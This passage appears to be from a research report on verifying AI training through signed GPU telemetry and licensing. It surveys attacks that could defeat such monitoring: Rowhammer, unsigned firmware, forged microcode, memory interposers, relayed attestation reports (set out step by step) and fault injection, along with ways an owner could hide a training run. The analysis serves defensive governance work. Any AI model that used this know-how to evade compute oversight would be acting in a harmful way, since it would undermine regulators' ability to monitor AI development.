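"Requires research and development" means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. That rating may be slightly too harsh on flexHEG, because Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power, though it is far from a complete interlock in a secure enclosure. The ratings come from one researcher's reading of the published literature, not a survey of engineers. The paper also repeats the outdated claim that NVIDIA's confidential mode cannot protect several GPUs together.

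The ratings still seem broadly right for a complete system. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that nobody had built the full design or tested it against physical attacks. Signed per-minute records would be a smaller project because they don't need an interlock or a log of every operation. NVIDIA could probably deliver a limited version sooner through firmware, although the sources contain no estimate of how long that would take.

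### When the records are accurate but miss the training

A regulator can notice when a registered chip stops reporting, but it will not expect reports from a chip it does not know exists. It therefore needs a list of chips from the manufacturer as well as the owner's list. NVIDIA could supply a manufacturer's list because it issues a certificate for each chip's identity key.

The owner might also claim that some registered chips had broken. If he wrote off 2,000 of 100,000 H100s and secretly ran them at 49 per cent of their peak rate, they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 118 days. The EU presumes that a model trained with more operations than that has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. A loss of 2 per cent might not look suspicious in a large data centre, so the regulator would need to see the broken chips or have the owner return them.

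Other chips may never have been part of the telemetry system. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a US Department of Justice case about a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes argues that restrictions on AI models can push work towards unmonitored hardware if users have no approved alternative. An owner could also use older accelerators or rent others in a country that does not require telemetry.

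Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat finding undeclared data centres as a separate problem from checking declared work. Telemetry can help account for the computing power of a known data centre, but it cannot show that no others exist. For that, they rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. An interlock would help if the owner brought a model from a hidden site into a monitored one, because the model would arrive as unexplained data, but not if the model stayed at the hidden site.

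A chip with genuine firmware can still produce a false record if its inputs are wrong. If someone alters a power sensor to report half the true current, the firmware will add up the false readings correctly and sign the result. Attestation will pass because the code has not changed. Trusted telemetry therefore has to protect both the firmware and the path from the sensor to the firmware.

An owner might also evade a meter that counts only tensor-core activity by running the training on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic circuits. This would be slow because tensor cores are much more efficient at matrix multiplication, which makes up over 90 per cent of the arithmetic in large language models, according to analyses cited by Monfared and colleagues. A meter could detect this by counting activity in the ordinary circuits too.

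Comparing several measurements makes false inputs harder to hide. A record showing 39,000 joules of energy use but almost no arithmetic would warrant investigation, although a program that mostly moves data could produce a similar record. Baker and colleagues propose using external sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how much computation a data centre should have done, then checking whether the declared work adds up to that amount.

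### Reporting and enforcement

All these designs can only report, leaving people to decide what to do about a suspicious record, but the same meter could also enforce a limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a licensing system as a combination of licences, meters and "throttling actions", which restrict the chip when its licence runs out. Intel already sells licences that unlock certain features of its processors, through a product called Intel On Demand.

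*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a regulator or treaty body issue licences for a fixed number of operations or a fixed period. A licence for 3.8 × 10²¹ operations, for example, would last an H100 about 90 days at 49 per cent of its peak rate. When the licence ran out, the chip would slow down sharply or stop until it received another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one scheme in which an unlicensed GPU would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance.

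Licences can reach a chip without an internet connection, on a storage device or through a one-way data link. If a chip needs a new licence every three months, its owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licence periods reduce this delay but create more work, and a late renewal could interrupt a legitimate job.

Enforcement can act before a violation is complete, whereas a report may reach the regulator only after the owner has trained a prohibited model and copied it elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues also argue that punishment may not deter terrorist groups, which may not care about it, or powerful states, which can resist it. A smuggled chip that could not obtain licences would eventually lose most of its value.

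Licensing would also deal with missing reports automatically. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip's next licence could depend on auditors receiving satisfactory evidence of its earlier use. An owner who cut off the telemetry could then use the chip only until the current licence expired. Under a system of reports alone, the owner could keep training while the regulator investigated.

Reporting is easier to secure than enforcement. It mainly requires that cheating leave evidence, so Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient. Enforcement also has to work against an owner who no longer cares about getting caught. A country that openly abandoned a treaty could assign thousands of experts to remove the limits from its chips, so the device would need to disable the accelerator before they succeeded.

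One design for this spreads up to 10,000 tiny off-switches across the chip, each controlling some essential circuitry and requiring its own valid licence. Each switch would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's 80 billion. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, switches this small probably leave too little room for defences against physical attacks.

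Mistakes also do less harm in a system that reports violations than in one that enforces limits automatically. If a meter wrongly flagged a hospital's diagnostic model as training, a report would lead to a question, while enforcement could stop the hospital's work. At the error rates of today's workload classifiers, automatic throttling would interrupt many legitimate jobs. A limit on total operations would avoid that problem, but it could not distinguish training from inference.

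Enforcement also faces stronger political objections than reporting, since few countries would want a foreign government to be able to switch off their data centres. Baker and colleagues recommend particular caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Reporting is the better choice for a first system because it relies less on untested hardware and still gives a regulator evidence to act on.

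## Which attacks work through software and firmware?

Trusted telemetry depends on firmware that reports correctly and keys that stay inside the chip. Researchers have broken protections on GPUs and CPUs without opening the chip, by running programs, forging messages or loading altered firmware. None of the attacks described here extracted the identity or attestation key of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, but several show how firmware checks can fail.

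### What an H100 exposes in confidential mode

Gu and colleagues examined what a malicious host could learn about a tenant using an H100 in confidential mode. They gave one H100 to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server.

Gu and colleagues scanned 4,194,304 register positions on the GPU. With confidential mode off, about 333,000 (7.94 per cent) returned a non-zero value, compared with 1,042 when it was on. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most registers do, so nobody outside the company can say whether those 1,042 values are harmless. Some are probably necessary for managing the card. The team asked NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why they are necessary. The scan tested only reading, so it doesn't show which registers a host could change.

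They then traced six routes between the virtual machine and the GPU. Each passes through shared memory that the host can read and change.

| Route | What the host can see or might change | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Sees queue positions and message headers; might reorder, repeat or skip commands | Confirmed leak; possible tampering |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Might work out a transfer's size from its timing | Possible leak |
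| Reports of GPU memory faults | Sees when the GPU records a fault | Low risk, because faults are rare |
| Unified memory, which gives the CPU and GPU one set of addresses | Sees SEC2's command queue; might redirect it | Confirmed leak; signatures should block altered commands |
| Memory wiping | Sees the commands; might forge the signal that a wipe has finished | Confirmed leak; possible tampering |
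| Programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform | Unknown | Unknown, because key software is closed |

The clearest case is the commands that the driver sends to the GSP. The driver encrypts the contents of each command but not its header, so Gu and colleagues could read the headers from the host. If a command fills more than one slot in the queue, the number of slots reveals its type with high accuracy. The host can also change the numbers that show which command comes next. This might make the GPU skip or repeat a command, although Gu and colleagues do not report achieving this.

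The timing signal is weaker. Across 4,394 transfers, those of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Gu and colleagues recorded these times inside the virtual machine, but they expect a host could observe the pattern by watching the command queue. The host could then distinguish large transfers from small ones but could not read their contents.

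These leaks reveal activity around a tenant's data, but not the data itself. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and hiding the timing differences. The forged wiping signal may be harder to prevent on an H100, because SEC2 cannot encrypt what it sends. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team but do not describe a response.

If a future GPU sent signed usage records through the same queues, an operator might be able to delay or drop them, but the sequence numbers and hash chain would show that records were missing. The operator could not alter a record without invalidating its signature.

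### GPUBreach

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, with the bits arranged in rows. If a program repeatedly accesses one row fast enough, charge can leak from a neighboring row and flip a bit there. This attack is called Rowhammer, and it works even if the program has no permission to use the neighboring row.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to take over an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU from the Ampere generation. They needed only to run an ordinary program on the GPU, without administrator rights. The GPU's error correction was off, as it was by default at two cloud companies they checked.

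The attack targeted the page tables, which record which parts of memory each program may use. Researchers found 34 bits they could flip in six sections of the GPU's memory, and nine of these were suitable for the attack. Finding each suitable bit took about three hours. After that, the attacking program needed less than 20 seconds to gain control of its own page table, which let it read and change all of the GPU's memory.

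With this access, they recovered another program's cryptographic key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. They also changed one instruction in an NVIDIA mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

They then took over the host computer. The host's IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, was on and confined the GPU to memory it shares with NVIDIA's driver, including the queue for messages from the GSP. The driver trusted these messages because only the GSP was supposed to write them, and it did not properly check their length. A forged message made the driver overwrite its own memory, which eventually gave the attackers full administrator control. Lin, Yan and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used data from the GPU without checking it.

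The attack replaced the GSP's messages in shared memory without modifying the GSP's firmware or taking over a security processor. The stolen cryptographic key belonged to an application, not to the chip.

A data-centre owner already has administrator control of the host, so the last step would gain them nothing. Bit flips inside the GPU could be more useful. If a meter kept its code or totals in ordinary GPU memory, Rowhammer might alter them after the chip had measured the firmware, and attestation would still pass. Nobody has demonstrated this, but the possibility is a reason to keep a meter's data in separate memory inside the security processor.

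Lin, Yan and colleagues demonstrated the full attack on only one GPU model. They repeated the host takeover on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4, a server GPU, but had to simulate the bit flips. They say the effect of confidential mode is unknown. They told NVIDIA about the attack in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

### Why error correction is no longer enough

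Turning on error correction stopped GPUBreach. With error correction on, the GPU stores extra bits with each small block of data, which let it repair one flipped bit and detect two. NVIDIA recommended error correction as the main defence.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) got past error correction by flipping far more bits than GPUBreach did. With error correction off, they caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Ampere workstation GPUs, compared with 45 in GPUBreach. Among these, they found 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three. Three flips can cause the GPU to "repair" a block to the wrong value without reporting an error.

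With error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on the A6000. Each one makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it. The program also keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after the error is detected, and can use the corrupted data during that time. Lin, Qu and colleagues exploited these weaknesses to take control of the system despite error correction.

The researchers showed this takeover only on the A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says it worked on all four GPUs, but the other three were in a cloud where the researchers could not turn on error correction.

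NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a research-computing organisation, NVIDIA recommends combining error correction with the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and using data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update alone cannot fully fix the problem because the weakness is in the memory hardware.

NVIDIA also says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the host takeover, yet GPUBreach succeeded with the IOMMU on. Both could be true if NVIDIA has since added the checks the driver was missing, but OSG's summary does not mention such a fix.

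The attacks may not work on data-centre GPUs such as the H100, which use a different type of memory called HBM. All four GPUs in GPUThor use GDDR6. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA saw no bit flips on HBM2e, one version of HBM, when it tried the same access patterns, and that the researchers found none on HBM either. This doesn't prove that HBM is immune, since attackers may need different patterns for it. It is also unclear whether the attacks would work on the A100, an older data-centre GPU. Its error correction is of the same class that GPUThor defeated, but an attacker would first have to flip bits in its HBM.

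### Firmware that nobody checks

Rowhammer attacks data after the chip has started. Attackers gain more lasting control if they can load their own firmware, which nothing prevents on some GPUs.

*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes an attack called MOLE on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. A Mali GPU has a small internal processor that schedules its work and can access protected memory. The operating system loads that processor's firmware from an ordinary file, and the GPU doesn't check a signature. An attacker who controls the operating system can therefore replace the firmware.

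The altered firmware could copy protected data at more than 40 megabytes a second, enough to copy a 1-gigabyte AI model in 25 seconds. It could also change a model's answers without noticeably slowing the model. The designers of the protected memory had assumed that the firmware was genuine, so encrypting or isolating the data did not prevent these attacks.

Hasan proposes having the phone's most privileged software check the firmware's signature and version, then lock the firmware in place. The check took an average of 1.34 milliseconds in tests on an emulator, not a real Mali GPU.

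This weakness does not directly apply to an H100, whose FSP rejects firmware without NVIDIA's signature. But the attack shows what an H100's owner could do if that check failed.

### A signature check that accepts forgeries

A check can also fail because its cryptography is flawed. In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed that several generations of AMD CPUs accepted forged microcode, the low-level code that controls how a CPU carries out instructions. The attacker needed administrator access to the host.

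An AMD microcode update includes a public key, which the CPU compares with a fixed value, much as an H100 probably compares the key in its chain-of-trust message with K. AMD used AES-CMAC for this comparison when it should have used a secure hash function. AES-CMAC prevents forgery only if its secret key stays secret, and AMD had chosen an example key from a public NIST document. The researchers could therefore construct a different public key that passed the comparison and sign their own microcode with the matching private key.

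In a demonstration, malicious microcode made the CPU's random-number generator always return 4. Predictable random numbers can make encryption keys easy to guess. Malicious microcode could also undermine AMD's confidential virtual machines. AMD fixed the flaw by replacing the faulty function, and tenants can check for the fix in the CPU's attestation report.

There is no evidence of the same mistake in NVIDIA's GPUs, which use SHA-384 hashes and RSA signatures. But an H100 may be paired with an AMD CPU, and Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the confidential virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection too. The GPU's own report would not reveal the problem.

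AMD's protections have had other recent weaknesses besides the microcode flaw. A bulletin on its EPYC server processors (AMD, 2026) lists one flaw that could let a privileged attacker enable a debugging interface and another that could let such an attacker install older security firmware. AMD has released fixes for both, but it plans no fix for the debugging flaw in the first two EPYC generations, which lack its current confidential-computing technology.

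The same bulletin includes one AI accelerator, the Instinct MI300A, which combines a CPU and GPU in one package. A flaw in highly privileged CPU code could have let an attacker run their own code with the same privileges. AMD released a fix in September 2025.

### A fault in boot memory

In April 2018, the security researcher Katherine Temkin and the group fail0verflow separately published a flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, a mobile processor used in the Nintendo Switch games console. Unlike AMD, which could update the code that checked its microcode, NVIDIA could not update the boot ROM.

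The ROM had a recovery mode that accepted data over USB. It did not properly limit the length of one transfer, so a connected computer could overwrite the ROM program's working memory and run its own code. That code ran before the chip had checked any signature, so the attacker could bypass all the later checks. The attacker needed physical access to the console but did not have to open the processor.

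NVIDIA and Nintendo could fix the fault only in newly manufactured units. Consoles already sold remained vulnerable even after software updates.

This flaw was in the Tegra's USB code, and nobody has reported it in an H100. The H100 still faces the same general risk, because its FSP also starts from ROM. A similar fault there could let an operator run his own code before the GPU had measured anything. He might then falsify the measurements or use the chip's secrets to sign false reports. Deriving a new attestation key for each firmware version would not help if the attacker could access the original secret. NVIDIA could revoke the certificates of the affected chips, but it could not fix the flaw in their ROM.

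### Stolen signing credentials

Even a correctly implemented signature check will accept malicious code if an attacker has signed it with the right private key. In February 2022, a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and later leaked two of the company's code-signing certificates with their private keys.

These credentials were for signing Windows programs and drivers, not GPU firmware. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them to stay compatible with old software. Other criminals used the certificates to sign malware so that it appeared to come from NVIDIA. Companies could configure Windows to block the certificates, but computers without those settings remained exposed.

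An H100 should reject firmware signed with either of the stolen keys, because it expects a different key. There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained NVIDIA's firmware-signing keys. But the theft shows that an attacker can defeat a chip's protections by breaking into its vendor.

Someone who stole the firmware-signing key could write firmware that passed secure boot on every GPU that trusted the key. Measured boot might still expose that firmware, provided the code that takes the measurements was genuine and the thief could not also forge NVIDIA's reference measurements. NVIDIA would also need a way to make its GPUs reject the stolen key, such as the fuses Caliptra uses to revoke keys.

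### Weaknesses in management controllers

An attacker who takes control of a server's management controller can restart the server and falsify the controller's power and temperature readings, even if the main operating system is secure.

NVIDIA has published several bulletins about such systems. In two of them, both from January 2024, it rated a flaw in the management controller of its BlueField 2 and 3 network cards "High" and a group of flaws in its DGX H100 and A100 servers "Critical". According to the public entry for one of the server flaws, CVE-2023-31029, an attacker who could reach the DGX A100's management controller over the network might run code on it without logging in. NVIDIA released firmware updates for the affected servers.

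The controller's own firmware checks can fail too. In September 2025, the security company Binarly reported two flaws in Super Micro's controllers that let an attacker with administrator access install altered firmware. The controller read the list of parts to check from the firmware file, so the attacker could substitute a list that left out the altered parts. One flaw bypassed an earlier fix for a similar problem. Super Micro released updates for both.

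An attacker who takes over a management controller does not get the GPU's keys, and the GPU still checks its own firmware. But an owner who can install their own firmware on the controller could make it report power readings that match false readings from the driver.

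## What can an attacker with physical access do?

A data-centre owner who wants to hide a training run can work on the GPUs in his own building for as long as he likes. He can also practise on spare chips and buy replacements for any he ruins. Signed telemetry from his GPUs can be trusted only if, even with this access, he cannot extract the signing key or feed the chip false readings. Cloud tenants seldom worry about physical attacks because they trust the cloud company to keep attackers away from its machines. In 2025, researchers showed how much confidential computing depends on that trust.

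### TEE.fail

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed an attack on server CPUs called TEE.fail. *Poster*, a short summary of the work by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes placing a device called an interposer between a CPU and its DDR5 memory, the current type in servers, to record the traffic between them. The setup cost less than $1,000, partly because the team bought outdated, second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

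The CPU encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory, so the team could record only encrypted data. But the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address. An observer can't read the answer but can see when it changes and when it changes back. If the observer knows the first answer was "yes", they can work out all the others.

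Repeated patterns like these revealed the secret numbers that an Intel CPU used while signing. The team needed only one signature to recover the key that certifies the CPU's attestation reports. The CPU had all of Intel's security updates, and Intel's verification system gave it the best possible status. The key let the team sign a report for any software on any machine, even one with no protection.

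They also extracted signing keys from a program in a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server CPUs. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but it does not hide traffic from a probe on the memory connection.

The traffic between an H100 and its driver does not have this weakness, because each message uses a new initialisation vector. Doing the same for memory is harder because the CPU has to track extra information for every block it stores. Intel's earlier design for PCs had stronger memory encryption but covered at most 512 megabytes. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel weakened the encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte.

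### How a false host borrows a GPU's report

An NVIDIA GPU's attestation report identifies the GPU but not the virtual machine using it. TEE.fail exploited this gap without breaking the GPU's security or extracting a key from it. *C8s* calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor" in NVIDIA's confidential mode. A verifier relies on the CPU's report to learn which software is using the GPU, so an attacker who can forge that report can pair it with a report from any genuine GPU.

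Suppose a company will send the decryption key for its model only to a server with a protected CPU and an H100. A dishonest customer has an ordinary server, a stolen Intel key and access to an H100 in another machine. The exchange would go like this:

1. The company's verifier sends a random number to the ordinary server, the false host.
2. The false host writes a CPU report claiming to be a confidential virtual machine with approved software. It includes the random number and a hash of its own public key, and signs the report using the stolen credentials.
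3. The false host forwards the random number to the other machine. The H100 there includes it in a genuine report.
4. The false host sends both reports to the verifier.
5. The verifier finds valid certificates from Intel and NVIDIA, a fresh random number and the right measurements. It encrypts the model's key with the false host's public key and sends it.
6. The false host decrypts the key in unprotected memory, and the customer copies the model.

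Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running software in confidential virtual machines. They ran two applications without any protection, including a front end for a language model, and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by using a report from a different computer.

A regulator with a list of registered chips is in a better position than this company. A tenant will usually accept any genuine H100, but the regulator expects a report from each chip on the list, and one chip cannot sign with another's identity. If the owner stole only the CPU's key, usage records signed by the GPU would still be trustworthy. A log kept by software on the CPU would not be, because the owner could forge the report used to verify that software. The owner could also forge the report for a workload classifier that a regulator runs inside a confidential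 virtual machine.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Shortly before TEE.fail, researchers disclosed two similar attacks on older servers. Both affected Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. SGX also matters for confidential virtual machines because an SGX program holds the key that certifies their reports.

Intel describes WireTap as passive because its interposer only recorded memory traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory accesses so that the attacker could read and change protected data. KU Leuven says the team's device cost less than 50 euros.

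| Attack | Memory type | What the interposer did | Intel technology affected | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Recorded traffic | SGX | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirected memory accesses | SGX | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Recorded traffic | SGX and TDX | Under $1,000 |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives times of under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. These times presumably exclude the months of research behind each attack, but an owner with many servers would need to do that research only once.

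The essay also describes how the attacks affected blockchain networks that let strangers join if their computers passed attestation. These networks are a useful comparison for a monitored data centre because in both, the person running the hardware may profit from cheating. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test network of one of them, Secret Network, and received a secret from which the network generates its keys. According to the essay, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had other controls on who could join or added them.

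### The manufacturers' positions

Intel and AMD exclude these attacks from their threat models, so they do not regard them as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 CPUs as affected, but says the research does not change Intel's position. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current CPUs with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations.

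NVIDIA published its clearest position two months before TEE.fail. In it, Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers on both PCIe and DDR memory among the goals of confidential mode, but they leave protecting the virtual machine's memory to the CPU's manufacturer. TEE.fail therefore defeats one of those goals through a component that NVIDIA does not make and that AMD and Intel do not promise to protect from this kind of attack.

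The main change in 2026 is a proposed way for a machine's owner to vouch for the building that houses it. In July, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposed a format for a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. A tenant could then refuse to send data to a machine unless a cloud company the tenant trusted had signed for it. Resetting a machine gives it a new identity, which cancels the old statement, according to *Mind the Gap* by Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services in confidential virtual machines. A cloud company could reset a used server before selling it.

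A statement signed by the machine's owner is of little use when the owner is the one being monitored, because the signature would only confirm that the owner controls the machine. A regulator could instead have its own inspector sign the statement after a visit. This would show that the inspector had seen the machine, but not what the owner did to it afterwards.

### Making a chip skip a check

Secure boot and attestation depend on a security processor executing its instructions correctly. Fault injection disturbs the chip during a check, for example by briefly changing its supply voltage, so that the processor skips an instruction or calculates a wrong value. Skipping a signature check could let the owner load their own firmware.

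Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of these attacks, compare the main methods:

| Method | Equipment cost | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbing the voltage or clock | $50–600 | 1.4% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | $4,000 to over $10,000 | About 2% |
| Laser | $500 to over $50,000 | About 100% |

The success rates come from single experiments on other kinds of chip, so they do not predict the results on an H100. Laser attacks also require removing the chip's packaging, which is slow and expensive.

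A low success rate is a weak defence against someone with plenty of time. If each attempt is independent and works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 1.4 per cent per attempt, about 330 attempts give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. If the chip takes a minute to restart after each attempt, this takes about five and a half hours, and a computer can do it unattended.

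The closest precedent for an accelerator is a 2021 attack on the AMD Secure Processor, the root of trust in AMD's server CPUs. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin disturbed the processor's voltage while it ran its boot ROM, which made it accept firmware they had signed themselves. They then extracted secrets that let them forge attestation reports. The attack worked on all three generations of AMD server CPUs that then supported confidential virtual machines.

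A similar attack on an H100's boot ROM could expose the fused secret behind its attestation key. NVIDIA has included countermeasures against electrical disturbance since its Turing and Ampere chips, but it is unclear how well they would work against an owner with a laboratory.

A common countermeasure is to repeat each important check, so the attacker needs two faults in a row. If each fault works 1.4 per cent of the time, both work about once in 5,100 attempts. At one attempt a minute, the attacker would need 16 days for a 99 per cent chance of success. That would deter a thief with brief access to a server but might not deter the server's owner.

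A fault detector can recognise an abnormal voltage and stop the chip. If it also erased the keys after a few detections, the owner couldn't keep repeating the attack. But a failing power supply might trigger it too, and the regulator would then have to decide whether the erasure was an accident.

### Measuring a chip while it signs

A chip can also leak its key without anyone disturbing it. A side-channel attack works out the secret numbers in a calculation from its physical effects, such as the chip's power draw or magnetic field. TEE.fail is a side-channel attack that uses memory traffic. On the AMD CPUs, it worked even against signing code that takes the same time whatever the key, a standard protection against attackers who measure timing.

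The same equipment would not work on an H100's memory, which is inside the chip's package and has no exposed connection for an interposer. An attacker who managed to open the package and attach a probe would find the data unencrypted. Reading the memory would not necessarily reveal the identity key, which is in the fuses.

Measuring a chip's power draw or magnetic field while it signs is a more plausible way to attack the key. These attacks usually need recordings of many signatures, and the owner can ask his own GPU for as many attestation reports as he likes. Telemetry would add more signatures, up to 525,600 a year if the chip signed a usage record every minute, or 8,760 if it signed one every hour. Designers can make the attack harder by mixing random numbers into the calculation, so that the same key produces different measurements each time.

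### What one stolen GPU key would allow

TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM extracted keys and data from CPUs. Stealing a GPU's identity key would be a more direct attack on telemetry. The owner could use the key to certify their own attestation key, claim that the chip was running approved firmware and sign any usage figures they chose. They could also defeat a location check by copying the identity key to a cheap computer.

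The damage from a stolen key depends on whether the verifier tracks individual chips. A company that accepts reports from any genuine H100 could lose its model to someone with a single stolen key, because many false hosts could use the same key. If a regulator expects separate reports from 100,000 registered chips, one stolen key lets the owner lie about only one of them. To hide training on 2,000 GPUs, the owner would need 2,000 keys. If each extraction took two days, a laboratory with 100 workbenches would need 40 days, assuming no attempt destroyed a chip. A flaw that let the owner extract keys through software would be much worse, because the owner could use it on every GPU at once.

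NVIDIA can revoke a stolen key's certificate only after learning of the theft, which the owner has no reason to report. Possible clues include the same identity appearing in use in two distant places, or a chip reporting little work while the building's metered power use is high. For 2,000 GPUs drawing 650 watts each, the discrepancy would be 1.3 megawatts. An inspector would probably notice that in a small data centre, but among 100,000 such GPUs it is only 2 per cent of their total power use.

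Revocation cannot recover a model that someone has already copied or undo a finished training run. It also leaves the real GPU without a usable identity, because NVIDIA cannot replace a key burned into its fuses. The regulator would have to treat the GPU as unmonitored or require the owner to replace it.

### Tying the reports to one machine

The obvious defence against borrowed reports is to check that they come from the same machine as the application the client is using. *PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a way to do this for programs in trusted execution environments on CPUs. Two protected programs on the same machine can derive the same secret key from the hardware, while a program on another machine would get a different key. The program that collects the evidence encrypts a random number with its key, and the client's application tries to decrypt it. Decryption fails if someone has relayed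 the request to another machine.

Flashbots describes a broader protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It combines the CPU's report with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the kind of security chip found in PCs, or a virtual version of one. The CPU's report includes a hash of the TPM's public key. The verifier also compares the two reports' records of the start-up software, which should agree if they come from the same machine. Flashbots has a prototype on Google Cloud. DCEA is designed for hosts whose software may be malicious, but it relies on the cloud company to protect the hardware.

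A GPU's report could include a hash of a key belonging to the virtual machine using the GPU. The false host could then no longer present a report from a GPU working for somebody else. But a customer who controlled both machines could connect the false host to the second machine's GPU and obtain a report containing the false host's key. The verifier would still need a trustworthy CPU report to know that the key belonged to a protected virtual machine, and a stolen CPU key would let the customer forge that report.

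### Protecting the links between chips

Blackwell's direct link to a confidential virtual machine uses two industry standards. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets the virtual machine accept a device as part of its protected environment, and Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link between them. Nertney and Mandakolathur say any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must be able to pass IDE traffic.

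IDE protects against a probe on the PCIe link. NVIDIA's existing software encryption already provides much the same protection, so IDE's main advantage is speed. Neither method would have stopped TEE.fail, because the interposer was on the connection between the CPU and its own memory.

A physical attack could expose the unencrypted NVLink traffic in Hopper's multi-GPU mode, as a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms. According to the same reply, equipment for reading NVLink is probably hard to obtain, the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and probing the link might cause errors that a user would notice.

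Those obstacles are real, but the price of reading DDR5 traffic fell from an estimated $170,000 to under $1,000 once someone tried to do it cheaply. An owner with a large budget could also pay for custom equipment. The risk is greatest for a company whose secret model runs on a customer's Hopper servers. An owner training his own model gains nothing from reading its data, but he might try to tamper with the links if a regulator relied on measurements of their traffic.

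### Enclosures, cameras and inspections

Cloud companies' main defence against interposers is to control who enters the building. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security. An outsider would find it hard to carry out TEE.fail there, and an employee would risk getting caught. When the data centre itself is being monitored, however, the attacker may be the owner, who employs the guards.

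Occasional visits by a regulator's inspectors are unlikely to catch an attack in progress. If inspectors came at random times, once a week on average, the chance of a visit beginning during a particular 15-minute attack would be about 0.15 per cent. The interposer would be easy to see while in place, but the owner would still have the key after removing it, and the server might then look normal.

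A tamper-evident enclosure is better suited to this problem because it can keep a record of what happened between visits. An inspector could seal each server or accelerator, photograph the seal's unique pattern and check the seal against the photograph on the next visit. The seal would have to cover the chip, the memory slots and the chip's power supply. It would also have to allow for cooling and cables, and the inspector would have to return or supervise whenever the owner needed to make a repair.

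FlexHEG's proposed enclosure would erase its keys during a break-in, so it would work even if the next inspection were months away. The owner might still find a way through without triggering the sensors, and could practise on extra enclosures if the manufacturer sold them freely.

Cameras can monitor a server when it has to be open. The owner controls the room, the lighting and probably the network, so he might block a camera or replay an old recording. The regulator would need cameras that sign their own footage, but the owner could try to attack their signing keys too. Falsifying two different kinds of evidence, such as a seal and a camera recording, is harder than falsifying either one alone.

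Most of these defences have not faced the attacker who matters most here, a well-funded owner with unlimited access:

| Defence | Intended attacker | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's hiding of encrypted memory | Malicious host software | TEE.fail got around it with an interposer |
| Intel's memory integrity mode | Someone who alters or redirects memory | Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM; it does not stop passive recording |
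| DCEA | A host that relays reports from another machine | Prototype on Google Cloud, which trusts the cloud company's physical security |
| PRA-TLS | Someone who relays reports from another machine | Formal security analysis |
| TDISP and IDE | Malicious host software, or someone with a probe on the PCIe link | Descriptions by NVIDIA, without results from a physical attack |
| NVIDIA's protection against electrical faults | Someone who disturbs the chip | Little public detail |
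| FlexHEG enclosure | A well-funded owner | No complete device or physical test as of April 2026 |
| Guards and locked data centres | Outsiders and dishonest employees | Everyday use by cloud companies |

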